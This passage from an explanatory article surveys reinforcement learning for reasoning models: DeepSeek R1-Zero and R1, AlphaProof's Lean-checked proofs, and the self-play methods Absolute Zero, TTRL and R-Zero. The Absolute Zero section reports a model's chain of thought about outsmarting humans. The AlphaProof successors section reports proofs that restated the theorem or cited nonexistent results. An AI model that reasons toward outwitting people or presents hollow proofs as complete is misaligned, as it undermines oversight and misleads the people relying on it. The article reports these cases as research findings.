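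The approach also works at a larger scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model without using human reasoning examples. After the first stage, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 71.2% for a 104-billion-parameter model at the same stage. As problems became harder, simple programs could no longer match all the valid forms of an answer, so Tang and colleagues had a language model compare each response with the reference answer.

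### Longer reasoning and the "aha moment"

As R1-Zero's accuracy improved, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek attributes this growth to the model's own adaptation, but its engineers also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. Both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

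In a response that became famous, an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began to re-evaluate its steps. Three people at DeepSeek listed words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check". These words became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had discovered a new way of reasoning.

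However, Liu and colleagues found that the base model already reflected on its work when answering their 500 problems. In one case it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues found another possible reason for the longer responses. The usual version of GRPO divides each attempt's effect by its length. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000, so wrong answers can grow longer during training. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. Removing both divisions stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer and didn't hurt performance. The formula in DeepSeek's paper treats each attempt as a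 whole and doesn't divide by length, so it isn't clear how much this problem affected R1-Zero.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Eighteen reinforcement learning runs started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these runs, but 17 of the resulting models still hardly ever wrote it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using it when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning that contained it.

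Reinforcement learning can still make a habit the model already had much stronger. OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote "wait" 4.9 times per thousand tokens before reinforcement learning and 12.4 times afterwards. To test whether the word signalled errors, Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error added. The rate at which the model soon wrote "wait" after an error rose from 47% before reinforcement learning to 74% afterwards. After correct steps, it rose from 20% to 25%. The word had therefore become a better sign of an error, even though false alarms also increased.

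These results make it likely that reinforcement learning strengthened a habit R1-Zero had picked up in pretraining, but they don't prove it. Kou and colleagues only studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they counted uses of a word, but a model can check its work without using that word.

DeepSeek's best evidence that a model can improve without copying another reasoning model is a smaller experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first of the current reasoning models, so its training text could not have included output from such models. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. These scores don't show how much of that ability was already in the base model.

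### What people still supplied

R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, but it had seen many human solutions in pretraining. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including large amounts of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this text let the model produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from other AI systems, though DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately.

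People also supplied the problems and the means of checking them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1-Zero's reasoning data as coming from unknown sources. DeepSeek's revised paper gives more detail about the reasoning problems it used for reinforcement learning:

| Subject | Number of problems | How a program checks an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 exam and competition problems | Reference answer |
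| Programming | 17,000 competition problems, plus 8,000 bugs from real projects | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 multiple-choice questions | Correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 puzzles, some of them computer-generated | Correct option or value |

These figures don't quite match the training schedule. Training used 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps and went through the data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 problems, more than twice the number in the table. By either count, people provided at least tens of thousands of problems, nearly all with an answer or a test, so this training is at L0 on Yang and colleagues' ladder.

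DeepSeek's choice of problems also determined what the model could learn. It included no proofs, and its multiple-choice questions can reward lucky guesses.

The method also needs a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. The success of Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a small model can improve if its pretraining included enough mathematics.

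DeepSeek concluded that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large-scale annotation. Its experiment supports this for problems with checkable answers and a base model already trained on a vast amount of human writing.

### Bringing people back for R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek made R1 in four stages, and calls the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

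1. **Conversational examples (Dev1).** DeepSeek collected correct attempts by R1-Zero on thousands of problems. It fine-tuned the original base model on them after annotators and a language model had rewritten the reasoning in a conversational style.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning (Dev2).** This resembled R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. **A larger round of fine-tuning (Dev3).** The training set had about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek got by sampling attempts from the model and keeping the correct ones. Another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek again started from the original base model.
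4. **Reinforcement learning on everything (R1).** Programs scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", which users find more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this conversational style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says the style comes from DeepSeek's own choices, not from human-like intelligence. It also acknowledges that human ideas about good reasoning may limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw reasoning.

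The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, which is English for an English problem. DeepSeek tested this reward on a seven-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. The reward kept language use consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the reward models for general tasks only in the final 400. In a test with the helpfulness reward model, the language model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

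### The cost of readable reasoning

The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1* for all five models, in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
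| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a model judge's preference | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 is the original base model fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples, before any reinforcement learning. It isn't a later version of R1-Zero, so its lower score on the AIME (59.0%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero) doesn't mean the examples made R1-Zero worse. The base model scored 15.6%, so fine-tuning on an edited sample of R1-Zero's reasoning closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the remaining shortfall to the small size of the dataset.

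Dev2 is a fairer comparison, since it had both readable examples and reinforcement learning on reasoning. It scored 3.9 points below R1-Zero on the AIME, a gap of slightly more than one of the exam's 30 problems. Some of that difference may come from the length limit, which stayed at 32,768 tokens for Dev2 but doubled for R1-Zero late in training.

R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME, by less than one problem. It remained behind by 9.3 points on the other mathematics exam and by 4.3 points on graduate-level science. Making R1's reasoning readable could have permanently lowered these two scores, but R1 was also trained to write, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and it received less reinforcement learning than R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not train a version that differed from R1 only in how readable its reasoning was.

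Instruction following rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. About two-thirds of that improvement had already appeared in Dev1, so a few thousand examples accounted for most of it. Programming improved at every stage. The largest gain in AlpacaEval came at the end, when DeepSeek began to reward helpfulness directly.

None of these tests measures how easily a person can follow the reasoning. AlpacaEval's judge is given only the final summary, so the rise from 24.7% to 87.6% reflects better answers, not clearer chains of thought. The experiment with the language reward is more direct evidence of readability, but a text can stay in one language and still be hard to follow.

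Tang and colleagues had the same problem with their trillion-parameter model, whose reasoning was long and repetitive after the first stage. They had the model itself, rather than hired annotators, remove the redundant parts of its shortest correct attempt at each problem, then fine-tuned the base model on the results. Making the reasoning more concise did not lower accuracy on the 2024 AIME, where the model's score rose from 89.1% to 92.3%. Further reinforcement learning raised it to 93.5%.

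A language model also rated the finished model's reasoning as clearer and more logical than that of four other strong models. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that people would find it easier to follow, but the comparison used no human readers.

DeepSeek's results also narrow its original hypothesis. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without reasoning examples. For a model of this size, imitation worked much better than independent exploration. The examples came from a larger model that had already learned to check and correct its work, so the problem with human solutions is probably that they leave out these steps, rather than that the model learns by imitating them.

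### Post-training in 2026

Developers of leading open models, which anyone can download and run, still combine examples with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds the same pattern in R1 and Qwen3. Developers first use examples to teach the form of a good response, then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's judgment, and may repeat the cycle. Qwen3's training began with long worked solutions, then moved to reinforcement learning, first on checkable problems and finally on general tasks.

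*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following. Each expert starts with supervised fine-tuning on data from its own field, then continues with GRPO, using reward models suited to the task. A single final model then generates its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the experts assign to them. The paper describes the fine-tuning data as "high-quality, domain-specific data", which could cover both human writing and text from earlier models.

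DeepSeek has thus kept the algorithm behind R1-Zero but returned to giving models examples first. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, tied with GLM-5.3 on a broad index of AI ability in October 2026, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers have also started using reasoning examples earlier in training. The developers of OLMo-3 added chains of thought from reasoning models to a late phase of pretraining, and Kou and colleagues found that the word "wait" became about a hundred times as common during that phase. All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested also use the word regularly. A developer who starts reinforcement learning directly from a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, may therefore be starting with a model already trained on many reasoning examples.

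## AlphaProof: learning from a proof checker

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because they are hard to check. AlphaProof avoids this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It is Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience. DeepMind announced the system in 2024, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

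### What Lean checks

In Lean, a theorem is a precise statement in code. People usually prove it with tactics, commands that each change the list of things left to prove. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" can start with the tactic `intro P Q h`, which assumes "P and Q", names that assumption `h`, and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The tactic `simp [h]` then uses `h` to finish the proof.

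The tactics build a proof, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of it. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean is reliable because the kernel is small enough for people to audit. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without proving it, so AlphaProof's training environment rejects tactics that use it.

A proof that Lean accepts is a much stronger signal than a matching answer. On hard problems, an answer filter can accept more lucky guesses than real solutions, but Lean accepts almost no faulty proofs. A proof found on the thousandth attempt is therefore as trustworthy as one found on the first. Lean also needs no answer key, so it can check proofs of theorems that nobody has proved before.

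However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose a translation error turns a problem into one about a whole number that is both even and odd. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. Hubert and colleagues found statements with contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a public test set, and corrected them.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more subtle case. The team's agent, a successor to AlphaProof, solved formal versions of two questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of sets of numbers. Density has several definitions, and the proofs led the team to conclude that the formal versions used the wrong one. The agent then solved the corrected versions too.

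### From a million problems to 80 million statements

AlphaProof's neural network has three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Its pretraining used about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, with all Lean code removed. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics written by volunteers. Each example pairs one state of a human proof with the tactic that came next.

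Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate natural-language problems into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50. The translator then improved through a loop like STaR's. It translated problems that already had a correct formal version, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. When AlphaProof succeeded, the translation was added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

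The translator turned about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements, many of them wrong. When Lean experts checked the final translator on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they found it had translated 60% correctly. It translated 64% correctly on 50 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

Wrong translations are still useful because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose the original problem says that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2". The new statement is false, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it with the number 2. If training used an answer key instead, the altered question would keep its original answer, and training would reward the wrong result. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement,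 so its result is correct even when the translation is not.

This works only for training, because a proof of a different theorem doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular one is true.

### Searching for proofs and learning from them

For each attempt, the system picks a statement and decides at random whether to try to prove or disprove it. It then searches a tree of possible proofs, in which each branch is a tactic. At each proof state $s$, the search follows the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

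$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

$Q$ is higher when the estimated proof is shorter, $\pi$ is the probability the network gives the tactic, and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. $c$ and $\tau$ control how widely the search explores. Suppose both are 1, and the network gives two tactics a probability of 0.3 each. The search has tried the first tactic 15 times, and its $Q$ is 0.9. It has tried the second once, and its $Q$ is 0.7. The first scores 0.9 + 0.3 × 4/16, or about 0.98, and the second scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.3, so the search tries the second tactic next even though its $Q$ is lower.

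Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. Parts that need three and eight more tactics therefore give a score of −8 instead of −11. This rule encourages the system to split a problem evenly.

The network learns from the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, and the system discards failed attempts, as STaR does. It mostly works on statements it solves some of the time, and it drops those it has disproved. A tenth of the examples in each training batch still come from human proofs in Mathlib.

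This stage took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with a short search. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more searching.

Silver and Sutton count proofs, a hundred thousand by humans and a hundred million generated, while Hubert and colleagues count 300,000 human proof steps and 80 million statements. The human steps could have come from 100,000 proofs if the average proof had three steps. AlphaProof never settled some of the statements but proved others several times, so it could have generated a hundred million proofs. Hubert and colleagues don't give a total for either kind of proof. Silver and Sutton's comparison understates the human contribution, because it leaves out the million problems that people wrote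 and the text used in pretraining.

### Training for a single problem

When search alone can't solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it practises on easier or related versions of that problem. Gemini writes these variants, which include special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. DeepMind gave it 791 examples of problems paired with variants. Gemini then writes new variants based on promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for each hard problem. AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem together, using the same method as before.

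The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved in two test sets, 258 past IMO problems without geometry and 189 Putnam problems.

| Method and computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam problems, but it used a thousand times as much computing as the longer search. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10.5 and 11.5 points. At that rate, a further thousandfold increase would have added about 12 and 14 points. The gains from search may well have shrunk before then, so the variants probably helped, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement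 came from them rather than from the extra computing.

With the full 500 TPU days, AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so hard to express that it took them more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on three problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so AlphaProof might have solved them without human translators.

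Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. Gemini proposed 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones. Of the three such problems it later solved, it disproved 99% and 98% of the proposed answers for two, but only 7% for the third. The third was the hardest problem in the competition, and only five contestants solved it.

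Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole exam. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

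The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 won gold.

### Why mathematics needed more human input than Go

AlphaProof adapts the search and learning methods of AlphaZero, which belongs to a line of programs that had already stopped using human examples. The original AlphaGo first learned from millions of moves by expert players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after about five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program that had defeated a champion by 100 games to 0. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*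 (2017), AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi.

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a system can do better without human examples, at least in Go. But every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and a program that plays itself keeps reaching new positions against an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics has no single starting point that leads to all its problems, so AlphaProof needed people to supply them. A program could generate endless true statements about sums, but few would help it learn to solve an Olympiad problem. Hubert and colleagues say that giving AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting remains an open question.

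The possible moves also differ, since a Go player chooses from at most 361 points, while a tactic can be almost any text. Random text would hardly ever be a valid proof step, so a system that started from nothing would rarely succeed. AlphaProof avoided this problem through pretraining and then training on Mathlib's human proofs. Hubert and colleagues report no version trained without those proofs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the proofs also limited what AlphaProof learned, as DeepSeek suspected human solutions do.

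Mathlib also provided the concepts AlphaProof worked with. Mathlib's geometry section lacked so many definitions that experts couldn't state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean, so DeepMind needed AlphaGeometry 2. For other subjects, the team added some definitions and about 100 elementary theorems.

### AlphaProof's successors

By 2026, general language models had taken over most of AlphaProof's role. AlphaProof Nexus, the system that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. Its most elaborate version can also use AlphaProof to prove individual steps, and it uses a cheaper model to rank unfinished proofs so that it can build on the best ones. This version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492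 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

The failures show how much the system depended on Lean. In many unfinished proofs, the agent had left one step unproved, and that step restated the theorem. In others, it relied on "established results" that didn't exist. A human reader might have missed these gaps, but Lean rejects any proof with an unproved step.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine solved problems. Gemini with only Lean's feedback solved all nine, though it cost two to five times as much as the elaborate version on two of them. Neither AlphaProof's search on its own nor the simple system with smaller Gemini models solved any. General ability, combined with a proof checker, therefore mattered more than AlphaProof's specialised training. The test covered only problems that the elaborate version had already solved, so it doesn't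 show how many of the 353 the simple system would have solved.

*Eureka* (2026) reports a similar result for competition problems. It used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with no special training for the task, and feedback from Lean to prove 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. AlphaProof's best score was 56.1% on the part of PutnamBench used to test it.

Translation into Lean has also improved. AlphaProof's translator handled only problem statements. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised the main theorems of two research papers, and their complete proofs, in about 27,000 lines of Lean.

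In November 2026, DeepMind applied the approach to software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. It reports that the proof is over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The proof covers selected security guarantees in a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library.

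## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and TTRL: self-made problems and self-graded answers

AlphaProof learned without an answer key, but it still used about a million problems that people had written. Three methods from 2025 were designed to remove human problems, human answers, or both. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks and a Python interpreter computes the answers. TTRL keeps human questions but treats the model's most common answer as correct. In R-Zero, the model produces both the questions and the answers, so nothing outside the model checks either.

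### Absolute Zero: tasks that Python can settle

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a single language model both to set coding tasks and to solve them. Each task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of the three. Suppose the model writes this program and chooses 3 as the input:

```python
def f(x):
    return x * x - 1
```

Python runs it and gets 8. That gives three possible tasks:

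- Deduction: the model sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 8.
- Abduction: the model sees the program and the output 8, and has to find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the model's answer, so −3 passes as well as 3.
- Induction: the model sees a few pairs, such as 3 → 8 and 0 → −1, and has to write the program. Python tests it on pairs the model hasn't seen, such as 5 → 24, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails. The model also gets a short description of the program, because endless programs fit any few pairs.

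A task enters training only if Python runs its program without an error and gets the same output twice. A list of banned packages keeps out programs that might damage the system. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

Python has much the same role here as Lean has in AlphaProof. However odd a self-made program is, it has a definite output, so the answer to the task is right. But Python can't tell whether the task is worth practising. For that, the model attempts each new task several times, and the reward for setting it depends on the share of successes, $\bar r$:

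$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves four times gets a reward of 0.5, and one it solves seven times gets 0.125. Tasks it always or never solves get no reward. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task the model solves just once.

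The table compares the main result with models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated problems. All of them started from some version of Qwen2.5-7B. The coding column averages three tests and the mathematics column averages six.

| Model | Curated problems in training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the starting model | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
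| Absolute Zero, from the Coder model | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule, from the Coder model | 22,000 in coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| CodeR1, from the Instruct model | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the plain base model | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero, from the Coder model | 484,000 in both | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero has the best overall score because it does well in both subjects. It leads in coding by only 0.3 points, and three of the four models trained on mathematics problems beat it in mathematics. Its 15.2-point gain in mathematics is still surprising, since it practised only on code. Training on AceCoder's 22,000 curated coding problems raised the same starting model's mathematics score by 4.6 points.

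Much of this gain may come from ability the model already had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions, scored 37.0 in mathematics and 46.7 overall. Absolute Zero training on the base model produced almost the same overall score, 46.8.

Larger models gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on curated mathematics problems.

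Training the model to propose tasks made a fairly small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain base model only to solve tasks, and prompted it to propose them, its overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it was trained to do both. Training on deduction tasks alone lowered the score to 43.3. The choice of task types, which people made, therefore mattered more than training the model to propose tasks.

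During training, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced chains of thought that worried Zhao and colleagues. In one, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. One strange passage from a fairly weak model is poor evidence of a real goal, and it may only echo fiction from the pretraining text. But the reward depends only on the answer and its format, so the training doesn't discourage such reasoning.

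### TTRL: rewarding the most common answer

Python can't check the answers to most questions, including ordinary word problems. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward only on the model's own answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program finds the most common final answer. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses.

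Whether this works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the model answers the question about Beth's cookies 20 times. Eight responses give the correct answer, 6, and no wrong answer appears more than twice among the other 12. The most common answer is 6, so every response gets the same reward an answer key would have given it. The average reward is 0.4, so the correct responses have an advantage of +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. Training therefore makes the correct answer more likely, even though most of the model's responses were wrong.

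Now suppose the question is how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents is a well-known tempting mistake. If nine of the 20 responses (45%) say 10 cents, six say 5 cents and five say something else, the label is 10 cents. Responses that say 10 cents get an advantage of +0.55, and the correct ones get −0.45.

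Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which makes it more likely to be rewarded again. If one round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and the others shrink in proportion, 10 cents rises from 45% of responses to 62%, and 5 cents falls from 30% to 21%. After a second round, the shares are 77% and 13%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes breaking it by checking answers with an external tool.

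Other remedies use only the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise trains the model away from unlikely answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) drops questions when the two leading answers have similar shares of the vote. Either rule could exclude the bat-and-ball question when its votes are split 45% to 30%. Neither would help if 80% of responses were 10 cents, because the votes would look like those for an easy question the model gets right.

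TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. On the MATH problems, the model learned almost as well as one trained on the same questions with the true answers. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one test also raised scores on others, so the model hadn't just learned answers to particular questions.

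The model can surpass the starting model's majority vote, which provides the first labels, because it votes again as it improves, and the labels improve with it. On AMC, another American mathematics competition, a smaller Qwen model's average score ended more than 20 points above the score of its original majority vote.

The gains on the AIME are puzzling because the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain them with what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the majority answer, even though that answer is also wrong. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of responses, so 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given.

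That figure flatters the method. When the label is wrong, the only responses that training makes more likely are wrong ones, however many of the zeros are deserved. The useful lessons must come mostly from questions with correct labels, or from habits that help on every question. (Some models even improve with random or wrong rewards, so a gain alone doesn't show that the labels were good.)

The results by difficulty suggest one such habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a strangely small difference. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%. Many of the early failures were probably rambling or unfinished responses, and rewarding agreement taught the model to give an answer and stop. On the hardest problems, accuracy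 rose only to 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

TTRL has no outside check, unlike AlphaProof's practice on problem variants. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority labels are reliable.

### R-Zero: a challenger and a solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the human questions as well. They made two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them, and trained each in turn:

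1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of the responses give the most common answer, the challenger's reward is $1-2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. Agreement of five in ten earns 1 before the penalty, seven in ten earns 0.6, and ten in ten earns nothing.
2. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions. A program keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten responses agree, and labels each with the majority answer.
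3. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO, and the cycle starts again.

Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after the first round, 48.4 after the second and 49.1 after the third. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.2 to 54.7 in three rounds. Training the challenger helped, since the smaller model reached only 44.4 with questions from an untrained challenger.

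The abstract of *R-Zero* also reports a gain of 7.54 points in "general-domain reasoning" for the smaller model, but this is the gain in an average that includes the mathematics score. On the three general tests alone, the paper's table shows a gain of 4.8 points.

Self-made questions did about as well as human ones in one comparison. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.0 after training on a labelled mathematics dataset and 49.1 after training with R-Zero. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled data raised the score to 51.3. R-Zero therefore seems to add something that the labelled data lacks, or at least to prepare the model to learn more from that data.

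The labels got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By this measure, 79% of the majority labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first-round solver's accuracy fell from 59% on first-round questions to 47% on third-round ones, so the questions did get harder. *VisPlay* (2025), which applies the same idea to questions about images, reports a similar fall in label accuracy, from 72% to 61%.

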